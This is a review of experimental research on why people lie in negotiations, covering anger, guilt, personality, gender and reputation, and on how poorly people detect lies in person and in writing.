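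Yusainy and colleagues tried to separate kinds of envy. They asked 804 Indonesian students to imagine that a classmate had beaten them in an exam and that they then had to negotiate with this classmate over whose idea to use for a joint project. Half read that the classmate deserved the grade and that they had a month to catch up. The others read that the grade was undeserved and that they had only a week.

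Students who felt hostile towards the classmate gave more deceptive answers on the same eight-item scale, with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation for envy that made them want to improve was 0.16, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for hostility and the pain of feeling inferior. So a negotiator who admires a rival's success may be no more likely to deceive than anyone else. But this study also measured intentions, and it had no group without a reason for envy. The two stories barely changed how hostile students felt (2.4 and 2.8 out of 7), so most of the evidence comes from differences that the researchers did not create.

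Outside the laboratory, Edelman and Larkin (2015) studied researchers who inflated the download counts of their own papers on SSRN, a large online archive. Their paper, *Social Comparisons and Deception Across Workplace Hierarchies*, linked this deception to unfavourable comparisons with peers. However, the deception didn't involve negotiation, and download records can't show whether someone felt envy.

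### Anger that has nothing to do with the deal

The evidence on anger is more detailed. In four experiments, Yip and Schweitzer (2016, *Mad and misleading*) made people angry and then had them deal with a stranger who was not to blame. They chose this incidental anger because people who lie to someone who insulted them may simply want revenge.

In the first experiment, participants wrote about an inspiring moment in their lives and received written feedback from another person. The feedback was either a neutral summary or harsh criticism, such as that the story was boring or stupid. In what seemed to be a separate study, each participant then sent a message to a stranger who had to choose between two options without knowing the payoffs. Option A paid the sender $2 and the stranger $1, and option B paid the reverse. The sender could truthfully recommend B or falsely claim that A would earn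 the stranger more.

Yip and Schweitzer told senders that strangers followed the message 90% of the time. Lying therefore earned a sender $1.90 on average, 80 cents more than the $1.10 from telling the truth. In the third experiment, which used smaller payments, lying earned only 20 cents more.

The other two experiments used an online chat. A "taster" asked which of four colas to try, and only the participant knew that earlier tasters had compared one of them to ammonia. Participants earned $1 if they persuaded the taster to drink that cola. The tasters in the chat and the strangers in the message game all worked for the researchers.

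| Source of anger | Participants | Money at stake | Lied when neutral | Lied when angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh feedback on an essay | 108 | Option paying $1 more | 61% | 82% |
| Writing about their angriest moment | 175 | $1 bonus | 52% | 82% |
| Video of a racist tirade at a shop clerk | 179, including a sad group | Option paying 25 cents more | 61% | 77% |
| Writing about an angering event | 102 | $1 bonus | 62% | 80% |
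| Writing about an angering event | 108 | None | 0% | 0% |

Across the four experiments, an average of 80% of angry participants lied when they could gain by it, compared with 59% of neutral ones. Only the second experiment is strong evidence by itself, and the difference in the third narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. But angry participants lied more often in all four, even though the researchers used three ways of causing anger and tested two kinds of lie.

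A bad mood alone doesn't seem to have this effect. The third experiment also had a group watch a sad scene from the film *Up*, and 54% of them lied, about the same as in the neutral group. Yip and Schweitzer suggest that angry people tend to blame others for what goes wrong, while sad people tend to blame circumstances.

The last row of the table shows that without a bonus, nobody recommended the foul cola, however angry they were. Anger made people more willing to hurt the taster, a stranger, for a dollar, but it did not make them want to hurt him when they gained nothing by it. The taster had done nothing wrong, though, so this doesn't show how people would treat someone who had provoked them.

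Yip and Schweitzer expect such anger to cause even more lying, but did not test this. They cite a 2008 study by Van Dijk and colleagues in which people were more likely to send false information to an opponent who had expressed anger than to one who had expressed happiness. A seller who pretends to be insulted by an offer might therefore win a concession but also be lied to. However, mistreatment doesn't always make people vindictive. In *Dishonest helping and harming after (un)fair treatment*, Leib, Moran and Shalvi (2019) gave people a fair or unfair share of some money, then let them lie to raise or lower the other person's pay. Some lied to help the other person even after unfair treatment.

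### Whether anger works by reducing empathy

Yip and Schweitzer argue that anger leads to lying because angry people care less about others. In a pilot study, 84 online participants rated their empathy using statements such as "I felt concerned for people less fortunate than me." Those who had received harsh feedback averaged 4.9 out of 7, while the others averaged 5.6.

In the second experiment, the researchers then tested whether anger increased lying by reducing empathy. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. The estimate for the path through empathy was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.43. The interval barely excludes zero, so the data only narrowly support this explanation.

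Empathy also seems to account for a small part of the rise in lying from 52% to 82%. That rise is about 1.44 in log-odds, the usual unit for such an analysis, so empathy's share would be roughly an eighth. About half of the participants rated their empathy after choosing whether to lie, and those who had just recommended the foul cola may have been less inclined to call themselves warm-hearted. Researchers would have to change empathy directly to show that it causes the difference.

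In 2018, Motro and colleagues also found more deception among angry people, but attributed it to impulsive thinking. They found that guilt reduced deception and linked this to more deliberate thinking. Support from a different team makes the effect of anger more credible, but it is still unclear why anger has this effect.

### Caring about the other side and understanding it

Empathy is easy to confuse with perspective-taking, which means working out how a situation looks to someone else. A seller who takes the buyer's perspective may realise that he needs a car by Monday. If she feels empathy, it bothers her that he could be stranded when the car she is selling breaks down.

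In *Moral Emotions and Unethical Bargaining*, Cohen (2010) compared empathy and perspective-taking as personality traits. In two studies, more empathetic people disapproved more strongly of misrepresentation, inappropriate information gathering, attacks on an opponent's network and faked emotions, but people who were better at taking another's perspective did not. This fits Yip and Schweitzer's explanation, but Cohen measured attitudes, which predicted conduct only moderately in the leasing role-play described earlier. Both studies were correlational, so they can't show that making people more empathetic would make them more honest.

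Perspective-taking may fail to deter lying because it helps honest and dishonest negotiators alike. In experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, a team led by Jason Pierce found that it can even encourage unethical behaviour in competitive situations. The team reasoned that imagining a competitor's point of view draws attention to how he might threaten one's own interests.

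In six later studies, Yip and Schweitzer (2019) found that anger also reduces perspective-taking, whether or not the situation at hand caused the anger. Advising an angry negotiator to see things from the buyer's side might restore her understanding of him but not her concern for him. If Cohen's results carry over to behaviour, only the concern would make her more honest.

*Lying Because We Care* reports that compassion makes people more likely to tell lies meant to benefit others. For example, a compassionate car seller might admit to a nervous first-time buyer that the transmission is failing, but falsely reassure him that he negotiated well.

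### Guilt about letting someone down

People who care about a buyer can expect to feel guilty if they deceive him, but they may also dislike lying in itself, whoever gets hurt. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a game with real money to study the difference between these two motives.

The first player could end the game at once, with $5 for each player, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid the first player $12 unless it came up 1. The roll paid the first player $10 on average. In some sessions, the second player could send the first a message beforehand, and many promised to roll.

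Breaking that promise gained her $4. If she simply dislikes lying, she keeps her word whenever lying bothers her by more than $4, whatever the first player expects. Charness and Dufwenberg proposed instead that people feel guilty about disappointing others, which they call guilt aversion. Let τ be the probability of rolling that she thinks he expects, and let γ be how much each dollar of his disappointment bothers her. He then expects $10τ and would get nothing, so she rolls if

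10γτ > 4

Suppose γ is 0.6. If she thinks he is 90% sure she will roll, her guilt from not rolling is equivalent to losing $5.40, so she rolls. If she thinks he is 50% sure, it is equivalent to losing $3, so she takes the $14. Guilt aversion therefore predicts that behaviour depends on what people think others expect, while a fixed dislike of lying does not.

To test this, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the first players how many second players they thought would roll, and asked the second players to estimate those guesses. Second players who chose to roll tended to think the first players expected it. They also rolled more often when they could send a message (28 of 42, or 67%) than when they couldn't (20 of 45, or 44%).

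These results fit guilt aversion, but they don't rule out a dislike of breaking promises, because a promise both changes what the other player expects and commits the speaker. Someone who already plans to be fair may also assume that others expect fairness from her. Her plans would then shape her beliefs about their expectations, rather than the reverse.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises to avoid guilt about disappointing others or because they care about keeping their word. After the messages, he secretly switched some first players, so a second player might face someone who was relying on a promise from somebody else. The new partner's expectations were just as high, so guilt aversion predicts that the second player would treat both partners alike. But people were more likely to honour their own promises than a stranger's. Vanberg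 concluded that people care about keeping their word for its own sake, so expected guilt cannot be the whole explanation.

Both experiments concerned promises about future conduct, so the closest match in a negotiation is a seller who promises to replace the tyres after the sale. Nobody had to state a false fact or haggle over a price. Expected guilt may differ from the guilt people feel after a lie. People also seem to feel less guilt towards machines.

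If guilt aversion extends to ordinary bargaining, it could help explain why negotiators forgive bluffs about limits more readily than lies about facts. A buyer who never expected to hear the seller's true minimum price isn't let down when she inflates it. But if he has told her that he needs the car to drive to work every morning, she knows how hiding its breakdowns would let him down.

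## Who lies, and who gets lied to

In the anger experiments, some angry participants told the truth and some calm ones lied. Researchers have linked some of the differences between people in the same situation and mood to personality, confidence and gender. They have also asked whether liars treat some targets differently from others.

### Machiavellianism and moral identity

Machiavellianism is a personality trait whose key features, according to *Machiavellian Ways to Academic Cheating*, are manipulating others, disregarding conventional morality and taking a cynical view of human nature. Moral identity, which is close to the opposite, is the degree to which people see traits such as fairness, kindness and honesty as part of who they are. Researchers usually measure both with questionnaires.

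*A social-cognitive approach to understanding gender differences in negotiator ethics* (Kennedy, Kray and Ku, 2017) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which Machiavellianism had a correlation of 0.27 with unethical choices, though that figure does not come from negotiations. Wu's *Ethical and unethical negotiation tactic usage* reports two studies in which people high in Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy were more likely to choose unethical negotiating tactics. A third study, in which people negotiated face to face, gave only limited support for this. So Machiavellians say they would use such tactics, but there is little evidence that they lie more when they bargain.

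The evidence on moral identity is better, because Kennedy and colleagues could compare it with both attitudes and conduct.

| What researchers measured | Participants | Correlation with moral identity |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of tactics on the SINS scale | 324 | −0.24 |
| Intention to lie in a planned negotiation | 194 | −0.17 |
| Lying in a face-to-face negotiation | 112 | −0.31 |

The last row comes from data that Aquino and colleagues published in 2009. Business students played managers who had to hire someone at the lowest possible salary. The candidate wanted a guarantee of at least two years in the job, but the manager knew the company would eliminate the job in six months. Two raters watched videotapes of the negotiations and recorded whether each manager told the truth, refused to answer, concealed the problem or lied. The students had answered the questions on moral identity at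 least two days earlier, so they could not adjust their answers to fit their behavior in the negotiation.

A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation in lying. When the researchers split the managers at the median score, the figures imply that 29% of those with weaker moral identities lied, compared with 16% of the others. With 112 people, the true correlation is plausibly between about 0.13 and 0.47, which is too wide a range to conclude that moral identity predicts lying better than it predicts approval.

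Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people with strong moral identities lie less partly because they make fewer excuses. Psychologists call such excuses moral disengagement. A car seller might tell herself, for example, that a buyer who ends up with a bad car has only himself to blame. Students who accepted more of these excuses also approved of more unethical tactics, with a correlation of 0.51. Part of that correlation is automatic, though, because agreeing that bending the truth is all right is nearly the same as approving of misrepresentation.

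### Negotiators who expect to get away with it

People high in Machiavellianism rate their own ability to deceive more highly than other people rate theirs, according to *Cognitive processes during deception about attitudes revisited*. In *Confident and Cunning*, Gaspar and Schweitzer (2019) asked whether ordinary confidence in one's negotiating skills (negotiator self-efficacy) also leads to deception.

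In Gaspar and Schweitzer's main experiment, students took what they thought was a test of negotiating aptitude. Regardless of their answers, some were told they had scored in the 97th percentile and others in the 47th. Each student then tried to sell a used iPod in an online chat and received 5% of the price. Only the seller knew that the iPod had frozen twice. The buyer, who was really a computer program, asked, "The iPod doesn't have any problems, does it?" Among the 201 students in the analysis, 50% of those given the high score concealed the fault, compared with 35% of those given the lower score. Both figures might have been lower if the question had assumed that the iPod had a problem.

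Confident people seem to lie more because they see less risk in it. In another experiment, 120 online participants received the same false scores and then judged how likely their own deception was to go unnoticed. Those given high scores averaged 4.2 out of 7, and the others 3.7. Among 65 business professionals, confidence correlated with intentions to deceive (r = 0.42), and a lower perceived risk of detection explained part of this link in a mediation analysis.

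But the iPod experiment may show that self-doubt deters lying more than confidence encourages it. In a pilot study, people given a false high score rated their confidence at 3.60 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.18 for people given a false middling score. A similar online sample who had taken no test also averaged 3.60. The false scores therefore seem to have lowered one group's confidence without raising the other's.

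Koning and colleagues explained why weak responders lied more with the theory that people deceive when they have no better way to get what they want. Gaspar and Schweitzer think their results challenge that theory, which implies that skilled negotiators should need lies least. The findings may still be compatible. Nobody could expose a lie in Koning's games, so confidence about avoiding detection could not have affected who lied, but a weak position made lying more useful. A car seller who has no other offers and considers herself a smooth talker would have both reasons to lie.

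### Dark traits and relationships at work

Machiavellianism overlaps with other unpleasant traits, including narcissism, psychopathy, greed and spite. Sekhar and Uppal (2024), in *When the dark one negotiates*, studied what these traits share, which they call the "dark core", a general tendency to pursue one's own aims at other people's expense and to justify doing so.

Dolan (2025), in *People with dark personalities more likely to use unethical tactics in negotiations*, describes two studies. In one, 283 managers in India filled in questionnaires in two sessions three weeks apart. Those with higher dark-core scores reported using more of all five groups of tactics on the SINS scale. This tendency was weaker among managers who cared more about their relationships with other people. Dolan also says that concern for relationships "mediated" the effect. That would mean people with dark traits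 use these tactics partly because they care less about relationships, which is a different claim from the first, though both could be true.

In the other study, Sekhar and Uppal asked 221 business students in India to imagine being a supervisor negotiating with a subordinate. Across nine scenarios, they varied how much the two depended on each other (a little, moderately or a lot) and how much unethical tactics could raise the supervisor's earnings (30%, 60% or 90%). Students were less willing to use such tactics when the two depended on each other more, and more willing when they stood to gain more. Dependence made less difference among students with high dark-core scores, especially when the gain was large, so the prospect of working together again seems to restrain them less.

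Both studies rely on what people say about themselves. Someone willing to describe himself as manipulative may also be more willing to admit to false promises, which would make the link look stronger than it is. The students also faced no opponent who could object or retaliate. Wu found a weaker link in a live negotiation than in questionnaires, so a manager's dark-core score may predict his conduct less well than these results suggest.

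### Men, women and the size of the prize

Men approve of unethical tactics more than women do. On the SINS scale, the 324 students whom Kennedy and colleagues surveyed averaged 3.3 out of 7 if they were men and 2.7 if they were women. Observed lying differs less consistently. Two of the comparisons below come from earlier research that Kennedy and colleagues cite, and the online experiment comes from *Deceptive Tactics in Negotiation*, by Harvard's Program on Negotiation. The last row is from a real-estate role-play by Kray, Kennedy and Van Zant (2014), in *Not competent enough to know the difference?*

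| Task | Men who deceived | Women who deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Economic game with a payment for lying | 55% | 38% |
| Online experiment with 252 US adults | 44% | 37% |
| Hiring a candidate for a job about to disappear | 28% | 18% |
| Negotiation by e-mail | 25% | 11% |
| Real-estate role-play in an MBA class (admitted lies) | 13% | 13% |

Kennedy and colleagues attribute the gap to moral identity. They pooled 33 samples with a total of 19,797 people and found that women had stronger moral identities, with a correlation of 0.21 between gender and moral identity. If one picked a man and a woman at random, the woman would have the stronger moral identity about 62% of the time. (The article says 66%, but its own effect size implies the lower figure.)

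That difference explains only a little of the gap in approval. The survey of 324 students supported the idea that women's stronger moral identities lead them to make fewer excuses and so to approve of fewer tactics. Going by the article's coefficients, this effect accounts for roughly 6% of the gap.

The managers in the hiring role-play could win either $50 or $150. Among women, 7% lied for the small prize and 28% for the large one. Among men, 33% lied for the small prize and 23% for the large one, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that a large reward makes people less mindful of their moral identity, which affects women more because their moral identity is stronger to begin with.

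This conclusion comes from a small sample. The women's percentages correspond to 2 of 30 and 10 of 36, and there were only 46 men. Also, half of the managers competed for the prize by negotiating the lowest salary, while the other half could win it only in a random draw. Lying couldn't help anyone win the draw, yet the researchers found no clear sign that the size of the prize mattered less in that group. They suggest that some students may have misunderstood the draw.

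In a follow-up, 194 students prepared for a similar negotiation with a $100 prize, but the negotiation never took place. Women were more inclined to lie when the prize depended on their performance than when it depended on luck, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Men showed no clear difference, and men and women were equally inclined to lie overall.

Factors other than money can also close the gap between men and women. In earlier work, Thompson and Pierce found that men's greater competitiveness helped explain why they were more willing to use unethical tactics, while the results for empathy varied. Among Chilean business students, the more empathetic were less willing to use such tactics, but men and women were equally empathetic.

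In *Feeling Competitiveness or Empathy Towards Negotiation Counterparts Mitigates Sex Differences in Lying*, the same two researchers (Pierce and Thompson, 2022) then changed how people felt about the other party. Participants in one experiment imagined owning a jewellery shop and selling an old dime for a client called Terry. A collector had offered $150, but Terry knew only that the coin was probably worth between $50 and $200. Participants wrote to Terry saying what the collector would pay and how much of it Terry would get. Some read that Terry was a stranger, some that Terry ran the town's largest jewellery shop and boasted of taking their customers, and others that Terry was a respected pensioner who sold belongings to buy presents for poor children.

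Men were more willing than women to lie, but only when participants felt neutral about Terry. In two further experiments, making people feel competitive led women to lie more, and making them feel empathy led men to lie less. Either feeling removed the difference between the sexes, so it is misleading to call one sex simply more honest. Women seem to lie less than men to strangers when the stakes are low, and about as much when they have a strong reason to lie or to be honest.

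### Lies told to women and to men

Kray and colleagues begin their article with a former car salesman's remark that women topped his list of customers who were easy to mislead. To see whether other people share this view, they asked 131 online participants to imagine selling a used car to a typical buyer called Patricia, a typical buyer called Michael, or a buyer of unstated gender.

| Average rating (1–7) | Female buyer | Male buyer | Gender not stated |
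|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to mislead | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Competent | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Warm | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Participants, including female participants, thought women were easier to mislead than men. Women's lower ratings for competence helped explain this difference, but their higher ratings for warmth did not. Participants did not regard women as gullible in absolute terms, since no average rating for being easy to mislead was above the midpoint of 4.

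Kray and colleagues then described the buyer's character directly. They had 328 participants read about someone selling an antique chair with a defective leg that would cost $250 to repair. The buyer was a man or a woman, was either warm and kind or stubborn and arrogant, and either had or lacked good business sense and ambition. Participants expected incompetent buyers to ask fewer probing questions and sellers to be less honest with them. They also thought warm buyers were less likely to question the seller, but expected sellers to treat them more honestly.

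The buyer's gender had no overall effect on these ratings. Once people knew whether a buyer had business sense, they apparently didn't need to guess it from gender. A woman who shows early on that she has business sense might therefore avoid some of the lies she would otherwise be told because of the stereotype. However, the study measured only what people expected a seller to do.

To test whether negotiators lie more to women, the researchers used records from six sections of an MBA negotiation course. The 298 students worked in 149 pairs, which spent up to an hour negotiating the sale of a property. The seller's agent wanted the property put to a tasteful and preferably residential use. The buyer planned a high-rise hotel, but the buyer's agent was not allowed to reveal this. The buyer's agent could say that she was not authorised to discuss the plans and risk losing the deal, or she could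 lie and say that the buyer planned luxury flats.

After the negotiation, buyers said whether they had lied about the plans, which the instructors had not yet revealed. They admitted lying to 22% of the women and 5% of the men.

| Buyer's agent | Admitted lying to female sellers | Admitted lying to male sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 24% (11 of 46) | 3% (2 of 58) |
| Women | 17% (2 of 12) | 11% (2 of 18) |
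| All buyers | 22% (13 of 58) | 5% (4 of 76) |

The difference comes almost entirely from male buyers. There were too few female buyers to show whether women also lie more to women.

Sellers' accounts showed the same pattern. Two coders rated what each seller believed about the buyer's plans from 0 (the buyer had revealed the hotel) to 4 (the buyer had told a blatant lie). Female sellers averaged 2.5 and male sellers 1.8. Buyers told women more blatant lies and were more likely to tell men honestly that they could not discuss the plans. Because these accounts agree with the buyers' admissions, women probably did not simply misunderstand more of what they heard.

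Pairs with a female seller reached a deal 82% of the time, compared with 70% for pairs with a male seller. In this exercise a deal was bad for the seller, because the seller's client did not want the hotel. Kray and colleagues argue that deception led women into more of these deals. The evidence for this is weaker, because the 12-point gap fell short of conventional statistical significance and the lies that buyers admitted to did not explain it, although the coders' ratings did.

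The study can't show why buyers lied more to women, because the researchers didn't record the conversations or ask these buyers how competent they thought their opponents were. Buyers may have expected women to be easier to fool. Kray and colleagues mention another possibility, that women were less willing to accept vague answers and pressed for precise ones, which a buyer with something to hide could give only by lying.

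Some evidence goes against a general tendency to deceive women. When Kennedy and colleagues asked 217 people how openly they would deal with someone buying their faulty used car, it made no difference whether the buyer was called Michael or Patricia. But people may not know that they would treat the two differently, or may not want to admit it. The effect in the MBA exercise may also depend on something particular to that exercise, such as having to answer for a client in person.

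### A reputation for honesty

In *The Advantage of Having an Honest Reputation*, by SimanTov-Nachlieli, Moran and Har-Vardi, negotiators most wanted the other side to see them as honest, then as skilled, then as friendly.

*When negotiators with honest reputations are less (and more) likely to be deceived* (SimanTov-Nachlieli, Har-Vardi and Moran, 2020) found that participants deceived an unfamiliar counterpart less when they had heard that the counterpart was honest than when they had heard that the counterpart was friendly or proficient. Participants expected to feel more guilt and less pride about lying to an honest person, and they expected such a person to be honest in return.

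This may help explain why research on trust has given mixed results, including the "opportunistic betrayal" that Olekalns and Smith reported. A kind person may seem likely to forgive a lie, whereas lying to an honest person feels like breaking an agreement to be truthful. Yet kindness and honesty are easy to lump together as signs of a cooperative person.

A reputation for honesty protects a negotiator only while it lasts. SimanTov-Nachlieli and colleagues had participants face a supposedly honest counterpart who then acted deceptively. The advantage disappeared, and in some cases participants deceived this counterpart more than one with a different reputation. In two of the studies, the researchers had first measured how often participants generally lie, and the backlash was strongest among those who typically don't. A car seller known for her honesty therefore has more to lose from a single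 exposed lie than one known for driving a hard bargain, particularly with honest buyers.

### Personality compared with circumstances

Expressing some of these effects as correlations puts them on roughly the same scale. The table leaves out minus signs and includes several situational effects from earlier experiments.

| Influence on lying | Type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker moral identity, in the hiring role-play | Liar | 0.31 |
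| Being a man, in the hiring role-play | Liar | 0.12 |
| Facing a female seller, in the MBA class | Target | 0.26 |
| A high score on a false aptitude test | Situation | 0.15 |
| Anger at somebody else | Situation | 0.23 |
| A weak bargaining position, among responders | Situation | 0.23 and 0.41 |
| Reading that other people see negotiation as a game | Situation | 0.15 and 0.42 |

Individual differences are about as large as many situational ones, but changing the situation has the largest effects. In a similar comparison by Kennedy and colleagues, gender mattered about as much to people's approval of unethical tactics as whether they saw the outcome as a loss or a gain, and more than envy did.

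The ranking is rough because it depends on how strongly researchers changed the situation. Offering $10,000 instead of $150 might have produced a much larger effect. Questionnaires also measure personality imprecisely, which makes its influence look smaller than it is. The two correlations above 0.4 come from experiments with only 43 and 101 people.

Personality and circumstances also affect each other. In the hiring role-play, gender seemed to matter a great deal when the prize was $50 but hardly at all when it was $150, so studying only one of the prizes would have been misleading.

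## How well people detect lies, face to face and in writing

A lie in a negotiation helps the liar only if the other side believes it. They often do, because people are poor at distinguishing lies from true statements. Meeting in person doesn't make them much better at this, but it can change how often people lie and how much they trust each other.

### Slightly better than guessing

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 statements that each lasted a little under a minute, without training or equipment. On average, people judged 54% of the statements correctly. They would have scored 50% by guessing, since usually half of the statements were true.

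The judges correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Random guessing would have caught slightly more lies (50%), but it would also have mistaken more true statements for lies (50% rather than 39%).

Accuracy also varied little between studies. Once Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance variation, the standard deviation was about 4.5 percentage points. No group of judges averaged more than 73%.

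Bond and DePaulo blame part of this failure on the stereotype that liars are anxious and ashamed, so they fidget and look away. Judges who could see a speaker but not hear him were the least accurate, at about 50.5%, compared with 53% for those who could only hear him and 54% for those who could do both. Judges watching silent video believed speakers 47% of the time when the speakers had a special reason to want to be believed, and 54% of the time when they didn't. An honest car seller who badly needs the money may therefore look like a liar.

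### How a trusting buyer can seem perceptive

The judges judged truths more accurately than lies because of truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. They called roughly 56% of statements true. The communication researcher Timothy Levine warns that a single average accuracy for truths and lies hides this difference and depends on how many of the statements are lies.

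Suppose a car buyer believes 90% of true statements and 80% of lies. The table shows how he would do with 100 statements from different groups of sellers.

| Lies among the 100 statements | Truths he recognises | Lies he catches | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 83% |
| 50 | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 55% |
| 90 | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 27% |

Among mostly honest sellers, he seems to be an excellent judge of character, yet he misses four lies out of five. In a standard laboratory test, he would look average. If q is the share of statements that are lies, T the share of truths he recognises and L the share of lies he catches, then

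accuracy = (1 − q)T + qL

People in live conversations show the same pattern. *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* reports three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, in which accuracy rose steadily with the share of honest messages. It made no difference whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched.

Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's data, 343 heard equal numbers of truths and lies. Most laboratory scores therefore apply to settings where half of all statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the consequences of this convention.

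When lies are rare, an accusation is also weak evidence. Suppose a buyer with average skill meets 100 sellers, 10 of whom are lying. He would accuse about 5 of the liars and 35 of the honest sellers, so 12% of his accusations would be right, compared with 10% if he accused sellers at random.

### Detecting lies when money is at stake

In many of these experiments, researchers told people when to lie, and the judges had nothing to lose by being wrong. Negotiators decide for themselves when to lie, and believing the wrong person costs them money, so one might expect them to detect lies better.

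Van Swol, Malhotra and Braun (2012), in *Deception and Its Detection*, tested how well people detect lies with an ultimatum game. The sender knew how much money there was to divide, but the receiver did not. Some pairs were friends and others were strangers.

Friends deceived each other less often than strangers did, and they were less suspicious of each other. Receivers were therefore right to suspect strangers more than friends, but they did no better than chance at telling which individual senders were lying, and friends were no more accurate than strangers. Many receivers correctly judged their partner to be honest, because most senders told the truth and most receivers believed them.

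*Deception, Detection, Demeanor, and Truth Bias in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication* (2015), a later ultimatum game study from Van Swol's group, suggests why suspicion helps so little. Receivers became more suspicious when a sender's manner seemed dishonest, which made them worse at recognising the truth and no better at catching lies. Similarly, in Bond and DePaulo's data, judges tended to recognise fewer of the truths in studies where they caught more of the lies, with a correlation of −0.53.

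Belot and van de Ven (2016), in *How private is private information?*, found a little more skill at detecting lies. They had 310 people in Amsterdam, mostly students, play buyers and sellers. Each seller drew a red or black card and, standing in front of the buyer, recommended one of the two colours. The seller earned €20 if the buyer chose red, whatever the card. The buyer earned €20 for choosing the card's colour. Sellers with a black card therefore had a strong reason to lie, and they recommended red about 89% of the time.

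When sellers recommended red, buyers took the advice 62% of the time if it was true and 50% of the time if it was false. They were therefore right about 62% of the truths and 50% of the lies, an average of 56%, which is close to Bond and DePaulo's 54%. The gap between how often buyers took true and false advice still mattered to sellers, who earned 24% more on average when the recommendation was true.

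This result doesn't necessarily contradict Van Swol's. Belot and van de Ven analysed 2,785 of these decisions, so they could detect a small effect that might not show up in a smaller study. They may also have underestimated how well buyers detect lies, because an unsure buyer might have chosen red to make sure the seller got paid.

In half of the rounds, buyers could question the seller for another 90 seconds, but this did not clearly improve their accuracy. In the sales of faulty computers described earlier, a direct question led some sellers to admit the fault, so asking may do more to discourage lies than to expose them. Some sellers had to recommend one of two holidays instead of a plain card. This more complicated product gave buyers more details to probe, but the evidence that it helped them was weak.

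Buyers who were most confident in a decision did better, with a gap of 19 percentage points instead of 12. But Belot and van de Ven found no sign that some buyers were generally better at detecting lies than others. Their scores varied about as much as they would if everyone had the same skill. Sellers' results were more consistent, and those who persuaded many buyers in one half of the experiment tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.24. Sellers who felt confident that a lie had worked were right slightly more often than those who felt unsure.

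Useful clues do exist. Belot and van de Ven describe an earlier experiment in which senders' pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies. Receivers would have earned 16% to 21% more if they could have used this information. In a bargaining experiment by Ockenfels and Selten, observers guessed better than chance which bargainers had high costs. Objective features such as the length of the negotiation could explain their success, so the observers may have learned more from how the bargaining went than from the bargainers' faces.

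### Whether people lie more in writing

Belot and van de Ven cite a survey of 2,300 Harvard Business Review subscribers in which 89% said that face-to-face meetings were key to negotiating contracts. Meeting could be worthwhile if people lie less in person, even if it barely improves lie detection.

Van Zant and Kray (2014), in *I can't lie to your face*, tested this without letting people hold a conversation. Their 297 participants played a message game like the one in the anger experiments, in which persuading the other person with a lie would earn them $12 instead of $10. Some read their message aloud to the other person in a hallway, while others circled a message for the experimenter to deliver. Of those who read their message in person, 17% lied, compared with 31% of those who had the experimenter deliver it.

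The person in the hallway worked for the researchers and stayed silent, so fear of awkward questions can't explain why participants were honest. Losing their anonymity doesn't seem to explain it either, because delivering the message in person had the same effect on participants who had briefly met the other person before the game. When participants explained their choice afterwards, those who had spoken face to face gave more moral reasons, such as disliking lies. Van Zant and Kray conclude that facing someone makes people think about right and wrong, though some participants may have invented a moral reason for a choice they had already made.

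*The Finer Points of Lying Online* (Naquin, Kurtzberg and Belkin, 2010) compared e-mail with pen and paper. Neither lets people see or hear each other, so any difference in lying must come from something else. In one experiment, 48 MBA students each had $89 to divide with a stranger, who did not know the sum and had to accept whatever the student offered. Nicholson's *Business, Lies and E-mail* reports that just over 92% of the students who used e-mail lied about the sum, compared with 64% of those who wrote a note by hand.

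These percentages would fit 24 of 26 e-mail writers and 14 of 22 note writers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But Naquin and colleagues found more lying by e-mail in all three experiments, and people also felt more justified in lying that way. According to The Psychologist, the difference persisted in a version where players used real money, knew each other and knew that any lies would come out afterwards.

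The researchers suggest that people see paper as having more legal weight and e-mail as fleeting, although they point out in DePaul University's account (2008) that e-mail is harder to erase. They also acknowledge, according to PsyPost, that real deception is likely to be more complex than a single message about a sum of money, and more a part of continuing exchanges.

Rockmann and Northcraft (2008), in *To be or not to be trusted*, compared computer messages, video and face-to-face meetings in two social dilemmas, where each person gains by acting selfishly but the group does worse if everyone does. They studied how the medium affects trust, both trust based on feelings and trust based on a judgement of the other person, and how trust affects selfishness and lying. They conclude that video solves some, but not all, of the problems of communicating through technology. Van Zant and Kray cite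 this work as evidence that people are more honest face to face.

Other comparisons point in different directions.

| Setting | Media compared | Lying |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing $89 with a stranger | E-mail and handwritten notes | More by e-mail (92% and 64%) |
| One message about two payments | Go-between and face to face | More through a go-between (31% and 17%) |
| Van Swol's later ultimatum game | Text chat and face to face | No difference in the overall rate |
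| Conversations between students | E-mail, instant messages and face to face | More online, and most by e-mail |
| Everyday life | Six kinds of contact | Most by phone and video chat, least by e-mail |

The fourth row comes from *Online communication boosts lying* (2011), which describes Zimbler and Feldman's study of 110 pairs of students. The last row comes from the University of Oregon's *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?*, which describes a study of 250 people who recorded their conversations and lies for a week.

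The laboratory and diary results on e-mail seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Experimenters decide who uses e-mail and what for, but in daily life people choose a medium to suit what they want to say, and someone planning a lie may prefer a phone call because it leaves no record. A diary also counts an e-mail that merely confirms a meeting as an honest interaction, whereas Naquin's students all had something to gain by lying. In any case, the diary study found only small differences between media, and differences between people mattered more.

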